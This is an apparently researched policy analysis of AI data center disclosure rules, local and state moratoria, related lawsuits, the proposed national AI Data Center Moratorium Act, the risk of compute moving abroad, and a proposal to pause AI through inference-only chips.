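The public may not recognize the name on a permit. The applicant for the turbine permit at xAI's first Memphis site was CTC Property LLC, and Meta's Hyperion campus appears in Louisiana utility filings under the name Laidley LLC. Reporters and researchers connected both names to their parent companies, but that takes time, and a county may vote on a project before residents know who is behind it. Some developers also ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements.

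Tenants are harder to trace than owners. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The substations and turbines did not need to change, so someone relying on the air permit would still assume that xAI was using the computers. Epoch AI says it often doesn't know who uses a site or how multiple users divide it.

Utilities commonly black out prices and other terms when they file a large customer's contract with a state commission. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a competitor could use the terms in its own negotiations and an attacker could use detailed plans of a substation. But the redactions make it hard for the public to check whether a data center is paying its share.

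Companies also choose what to tell investors. An early draft of SpaceX's S-1 gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2, but the published version omitted the figure, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure*. Epoch AI's standard model assumes $12 million per megawatt for construction, excluding servers and networking. If the two figures cover similar costs, Epoch's estimate of what xAI spent on construction could be more than four times too high.

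### Disclosure rules

The United States has no complete official list of data centers and their power use. On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of every data center of at least 1 MW. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that 1,400 sites or companies would have to respond. The EIA will take comments until January 26, 2027, and wants to begin the survey that year.

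Other federal measures would collect data through utilities. Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 1, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The bill directs the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its annual survey of the power industry. In PJM's region, utilities will have to report customers of 50 MW or more to the registry that FERC approved in October.

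The Data Center Oversight Act, a bill from Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia, would go further. It would make the EIA publish information about existing and proposed data centers, including their ownership, energy and water use, and any nondisclosure agreements with public officials. Edwards (2026) reports in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power* that companies could face fines of up to $1 million a day for missing or misleading reports. The ownership rule would help identify who is behind shell companies, but an inspector interested in AI would also need the names of the main tenants.

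Annual reports are also slow by this industry's standards. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 grew from 239 to 946 MW of IT power in eight months, so a yearly survey could fail to show most of that growth until long after it happened. Satellite images and monthly utility data would be more useful to an inspector who wants to know about a training run before it ends.

Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, the European Union already requires each data center with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report its energy use, water use and size to a European database every year. The public sees only combined figures, because the rules keep data on individual sites confidential.

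The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing and energy used to train each one, and the Commission's AI Office can ask for those documents. It could then compare them with what is known about the training site. For example, a 20 MW site full of H100s would need about eight months to complete a run of 10^26 operations. If a developer reported completing that run there in two months, the AI Office would know that something was wrong.

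## Siting refusals and data center moratoria as brakes on AI

Permit files can help a government check what a developer has built. A local government can also refuse the permit, and in 2026 many did, mostly over noise, water and electricity bills. If Trenton, Ohio, keeps out a 250 MW data center for those reasons, its residents get what they wanted even if the developer builds it in Indiana instead.

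People who want a moratorium to force AI regulation need a nationwide halt that ends only when lawmakers have acted on AI, like the one Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026. A local ban fails their purpose if the project moves to Indiana, because the developer can train the same model there. They often campaign with local opponents of data centers, so local bans can look like support for a national pause on AI when many of the bans' supporters had other aims.

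### Bans, ballots and polls

More than 100 communities had adopted data center moratoria by March 2026, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters sided with limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, and in all six measures earlier in the year. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

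In November, voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. Seventeen of the 27 were full or partial bans, 11 of them in Ohio, and two others were only statements of opinion. Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, notes that many measures apply only above 25 MW of peak demand, which exempts an ordinary server building but covers any campus built for frontier AI.

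The results also come from places where opponents were already organized. Residents' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot in a September count, and towns without much opposition have little reason to hold a vote. No state has yet held a statewide vote on the issue. Backers of an Ohio amendment to ban data centers above 25 MW failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July, and they now hope to put it on the November 2027 ballot.

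Seven in ten Americans oppose data centers near their homes, according to a Heatmap Pro poll that Fortune (2026) covered in June. Their views on AI itself are less clear. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) describes voters' concerns as electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a nonprofit that warns about the technology's risks, thinks voters also want to pause AI development. His article *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) cites national polls in support. The votes cannot show whether he is right, because someone who fears AI and someone who objects to a noisy cooling system would have voted the same way.

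### New York and Texas

Statewide bans on data centers are harder for developers to avoid than town bans, which they can escape by moving a few miles. On July 14, New York became the first state to impose one. Governor Kathy Hochul's order halts new data centers above 50 MW while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and the state's climate goals, according to Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*. More than 12 GW of large projects, including data centers, were seeking grid connections in the state. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that the pause can last up to a year. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, describes a stricter bill that was on its way to Hochul in early December. Maine's legislature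 had approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

Texas matters more to frontier AI because it has the most large AI sites. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott stopped approvals until regulators had audited every data center seeking a grid connection. Developers have to answer questions about their tax breaks, power and water (ABC13 Houston, *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed*, 2026). President Trump called the pause a mistake, and Abbott defended it (Jones, *Texas Gov. Abbott defends data center pause*, 2026).

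Gov. Abbott's pause on data center approvals could delay about 300 large projects in Texas, though it left out many others (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). In September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, 2026). That could also delay developers who planned to avoid the grid with on-site gas. Abbott then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for an immediate moratorium, so the state's policy may become stricter.

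Neither state is studying AI models, so a developer that satisfied Texas on power and water, or New York on its climate goals, could resume building without changing how it trains or tests models.

### How many megawatts, and where they went

Developers canceled at least 25 data center projects in 2025 after local opposition, up from six in 2024. The projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 GW, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), which cites the data service Heatmap Pro. This is the best count in megawatts.

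Estimates of the dollar value of data center cancellations in 2026 differ. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the total by early October at $260 billion or more, with about $130 billion of it in the third quarter. Relae, another firm that tracks projects, counted only $64 billion in the same quarter, according to McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*. Of the 16 projects in Relae's figure, local governments denied seven, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew five. Data Center Watch, which also includes delays, counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, as TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports.

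Canceled projects totaling $260 billion could represent roughly 9 to 22 GW of capacity, depending on whether developers announced the full cost of a campus (about $30 billion per gigawatt, on Epoch AI's figures) or only the construction cost (about $12 billion). If only a quarter of planned capacity ends up in use, as Uptime Institute forecasts for large campuses, local opposition stopped about 2 to 5 GW that would otherwise have operated. The true figure could be higher, since only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. By comparison, the United States had a little over 20 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025.

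These counts don't show whether developers built elsewhere, so there is no reliable figure for how much of the blocked development moved to other sites. Some must have, because developers often pursue several sites for one campus. But moving gets harder as more places object. Heatmap News found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 ended in cancellation, and that around $1 trillion of investment now faces local opposition.

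A local refusal does not always stop a data center, even one meant for frontier AI. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later, according to a May article in Fortune (2026). The campus is part of OpenAI's Stargate program. The developer had sued the township, which settled.

### Are moratoria constitutional?

Developers are now challenging data center moratoria in federal court. Heatmap News' *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026) describes suits against Nashville, Tennessee; Wixom, Michigan; and Urbana, Ohio. The developer DC Blox, which wants to build beside Nashville's zoo, says the city's moratorium is a targeted attack that violates the company's rights to due process and equal protection.

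An equal protection claim is hard for a developer to win because a city may normally treat one kind of building differently for any rational reason, and a data center's noise, water use and electricity demand all qualify. A due process claim usually requires the developer to show that it already had a property right, such as a valid permit. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed one developer's suit partly because the developer was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was claiming, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The developer can file again.

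Developers can also argue that a moratorium takes their property without compensation. The Supreme Court made that claim harder to win in 2002, when it held that 32 months of building moratoria around Lake Tahoe were not automatically a taking. A pause of six or twelve months should therefore be fairly safe from such a claim.

Trenton's ban is more vulnerable because the developer had already started its project. About 80% of voters there approved a 25 MW limit in November. Giella (2026), in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*, reports that the real estate company Prologis had held a zoning certificate for its 250 MW project since December 2025 and says it has spent more than $42 million. Prologis sued nine days after the vote, arguing that Ohio law protects a developer who has spent heavily in reliance on a valid permit. The planning commission in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania,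 avoided such a dispute in November by approving a data center under the old zoning rules, because the developers had applied before the city tightened them.

Many moratoria may end without a court ruling. Suing is cheap for a developer, but defending against the suit is costly for a small government, Daniel Metzger of Columbia Law School told Heatmap News. Hill County, Texas, dropped its ban within weeks of a suit over an $80 million project. *Data center moratorium declared invalid* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the state's attorney in Logan County, Illinois, declared a 12-month moratorium invalid, which let the county resume considering a $5 billion data center.

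A town that blocked a data center to slow AI would be in a weaker legal position than one that blocked it over noise. Lawyers at Vorys, the firm that now represents the developer suing Urbana, have advised that constitutional claims may be stronger when a government singles out data centers without a sound factual basis, or acts on political pressure instead of planning goals. State zoning laws give towns power over land use, and training an AI model would be hard to describe as a land-use problem. Congress does not face this limit because it can regulate interstate commerce, although the owner of a half-built campus might still demand compensation.

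### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) defines an AI data center in two ways. A site qualifies if its owner or tenants use it to develop or run AI models "at scale," which the bill does not define. It also qualifies if it can draw more than 20 MW and has equipment typical of AI, meaning either at least 20 kW for a single server rack or cooling that brings liquid to the hardware.

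The equipment test separates AI sites from others fairly well for now. A bank's 30 MW data center with ordinary air-cooled racks of about 10 kilowatts would be exempt, while racks of current AI chips exceed the 20-kilowatt threshold several times over. A 15 MW building full of AI chips could still qualify under the first definition, so staying below 20 MW would not guarantee an exemption. A developer also could not avoid the rules by dividing a campus into several small buildings, because the bill treats connected sites under common control as one.

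From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building an AI data center or upgrading an existing one. The bill does not say whether replacing old chips with new ones counts as an upgrade. If it does not, existing data centers could still add computing power. For example, if Colossus 1 had the same computing power per megawatt as Colossus 2, it would go from the equivalent of about 276,000 H100s to about 400,000 without any extra electricity.

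The halt has no end date. Congress would have to pass one or more laws that achieve all of the following, and say expressly that the moratorium is over:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure they are safe and effective.
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the wealth AI companies create.
- New data centers do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They create union jobs, receive no subsidies, and need the consent of affected communities.

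The bill would also bar exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers or other large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws. No country has laws that cover the whole list, so at first the ban would apply almost everywhere.

The bill's enforcement provisions are weak for such a large restriction. The Energy Secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines. The department would publish quarterly reports on each data center's energy, water, emissions, noise and jobs, but would not have to disclose which models a company trains there.

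The bill's sponsors want to "give democracy a chance to catch up" with a technology that they think a few very rich people control. They point out that some of those people have said they would accept a slowdown. But according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would do so only if other countries slowed down too. The bill would instead stop American construction first and use the export ban to pressure other countries.

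Neither chamber had passed the bill by early December 2026. It will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. Krueger quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants a pause on advanced AI at the top of the Democratic agenda in January. Trump objected even to a temporary audit in Texas, so he would probably veto a national moratorium. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

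### Would a national halt buy time?

The case for using a moratorium to make AI safer depends on developers needing new sites to build dangerous models, so that stopping construction would delay those models. It also depends on lawmakers using the delay to regulate, and on the work not moving abroad in the meantime.

Developers may not need new sites to train a dangerous model, because the existing ones are already so large. Colossus 2 could complete about 3.8 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, 38 times as many as a recent frontier training run. Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take, but if 3.8 × 10^27 operations are enough, a halt on construction would come too late to prevent one. New sites matter more for experiments and serving users, which compete with training for the same chips.

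A halt would still slow AI development. The developer discussed earlier was due to increase its effective computing 8.4-fold in a year. If a moratorium froze both its buildings and its chips, better algorithms would still give it a threefold gain, but it would be almost six months behind its plan after a year. If it could keep replacing chips in existing buildings, it would be about four months behind. The delay would be longer if the halt also slowed research on algorithms, and shorter if companies stockpiled chips and installed them as soon as the halt ended.

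These estimates apply only to a halt that covers every site, not to a local ban that delays one project.

Congress is much less certain to use the time well. The bill gives lawmakers no deadline, but it would give AI companies a very strong reason to want a deal, because they could not build data centers until Congress acted. However, the deal would have to settle several issues. If a majority of Congress supported safety testing before release but could not agree on how to share AI companies' wealth, the testing law could pass and the moratorium would still continue because of a dispute that has little to do with dangerous models. Congress could pass another law to drop the extra conditions, but if enough members were willing to do that, they could have passed the testing law without a moratorium.

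New York and Texas officials are using the time provided by state moratoria to work on grids, water and tax breaks. Their work may produce better rules for data centers without changing how AI models are regulated.

### Would development move abroad?

Other countries can offer AI developers power, but each has its own limits.

| Place | How a large data center gets power | What limits a move there |
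|---|---|---|
| China | The state steers projects to regions with spare power | American limits on chip sales, and scarce domestic chips |
| Gulf states | Governments can allocate land and power directly | American export licenses |
| Ireland | New sites must bring generation or storage to match their demand | A small grid where data centers are already a large share |
| United Kingdom | Special zones offer faster planning and connections | A long connection queue and expensive electricity |

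China has the least trouble with electricity. It added more than 500 GW of generating capacity in 2025, around ten times as much as the United States, although much of it was solar and wind, which generate less electricity per gigawatt of capacity than gas or nuclear plants. Since 2022, the government has encouraged companies to build data centers in western regions with more land and energy. American developers are unlikely to move their frontier training to China, so the main worry is that Chinese competitors would catch up during an American halt.

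Huawei's data center in Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If it grew as fast as the record for data center capacity has since 2024, it would match today's Colossus 2 in a little over two years. China may have a larger site, which would make the gap smaller. But growing that fast would require far more advanced chips than China has been able to get.

The Gulf states are a more realistic destination for American companies. The United Arab Emirates plans a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI is set to be a customer and no elected county board could refuse the project. But the first phase is only 200 MW, and the chips need American approval. In November 2025, the Commerce Department let one Emirati and one Saudi company each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. That many chips would use about 112 MW and is less than a third of what xAI added to Colossus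 2 in a single expansion.

Ireland has already gone through much of what American states are debating. Data centers used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024, and for several years the grid operator accepted almost no new ones around Dublin. The Irish regulator reopened connections in December 2025, but a new data center must provide generation or storage equal to its demand and eventually match 80% of its yearly use with new Irish renewable power. The country's peak demand is about 6 GW, so a single 1 GW campus would increase it by roughly a sixth.

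The British government wants more data centers and has created "AI Growth Zones" to speed up their approvals. But in mid-2025, customers seeking a grid connection in Great Britain had requested 125 GW, while peak demand was about 45 GW. Many of those requests are as speculative as the ones in Texas, but a serious project can still get stuck behind them. British industrial electricity prices are also among the highest in the developed world, though an AI company could probably bear them more easily than a long wait for a connection.

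A chip shortage alone would not prevent AI computing from moving abroad, because an American halt would free up the chips that American sites would have bought. The United States has taken 72% of recent AI computing power, so the rest of the world would have to install about 3.6 times as much as it does now to use all the chips produced. Other countries could not find enough data center space with electricity within a year, but they might find a significant part of it in three or four.

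The bill's export ban is meant to keep frontier development from moving abroad. The United States has a lot of influence over the chip supply because American companies design most of the best AI chips, and existing export rules already cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The ban would cut off allies such as Britain and Japan as well as rivals such as China, and it would give Chinese chipmakers a chance to sell to countries that now buy from Nvidia. A one-year halt would probably move little frontier development abroad, but a halt of several years would move much more unless the export ban held.

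### Krueger's case for targeting chips

Krueger wants to pause AI but thinks a moratorium on new data centers "isn't enough." He would stop production of chips that can train AI and replace them with "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. He calls this a "hardwired" pause because the limit is in the hardware. Someone who stole or smuggled such a chip could not use it to build a more advanced model.

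The plan would cover existing sites, which a construction ban leaves running, and it would depend less than a ban does on trusting other governments. To cheat, a country would need to hide many existing chips or make new ones in secret. Secret production would be extremely hard because, as Scher and Thiergart also point out, only a few companies can make advanced chips.

Krueger and 26 co-authors calculate that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would use as much power as about 17 million H100s, so a remainder of 0.1% would be equivalent to about 17,000. If one group gathered all of these in one place, it could still repeat a recent frontier training run in less than six months. It could not easily go much further, so this gap in control would be far smaller than the one left by a construction ban.

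The harder problem is time, because companies usually need years to design a new chip and produce it in large numbers, and tens of gigawatts of ordinary AI chips will keep working in the meantime. Governments would have to collect those chips or supervise them closely. Someone would also have to decide which models the new chips may run. That choice matters because an approved model good at programming could help researchers find better training methods, which they could use if the pause ended or on any chips outside its controls.

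Krueger's plan would do little for people who object to the data centers themselves. Companies would still want large ones to run approved models, and a 250 MW data center could still be built near Trenton.
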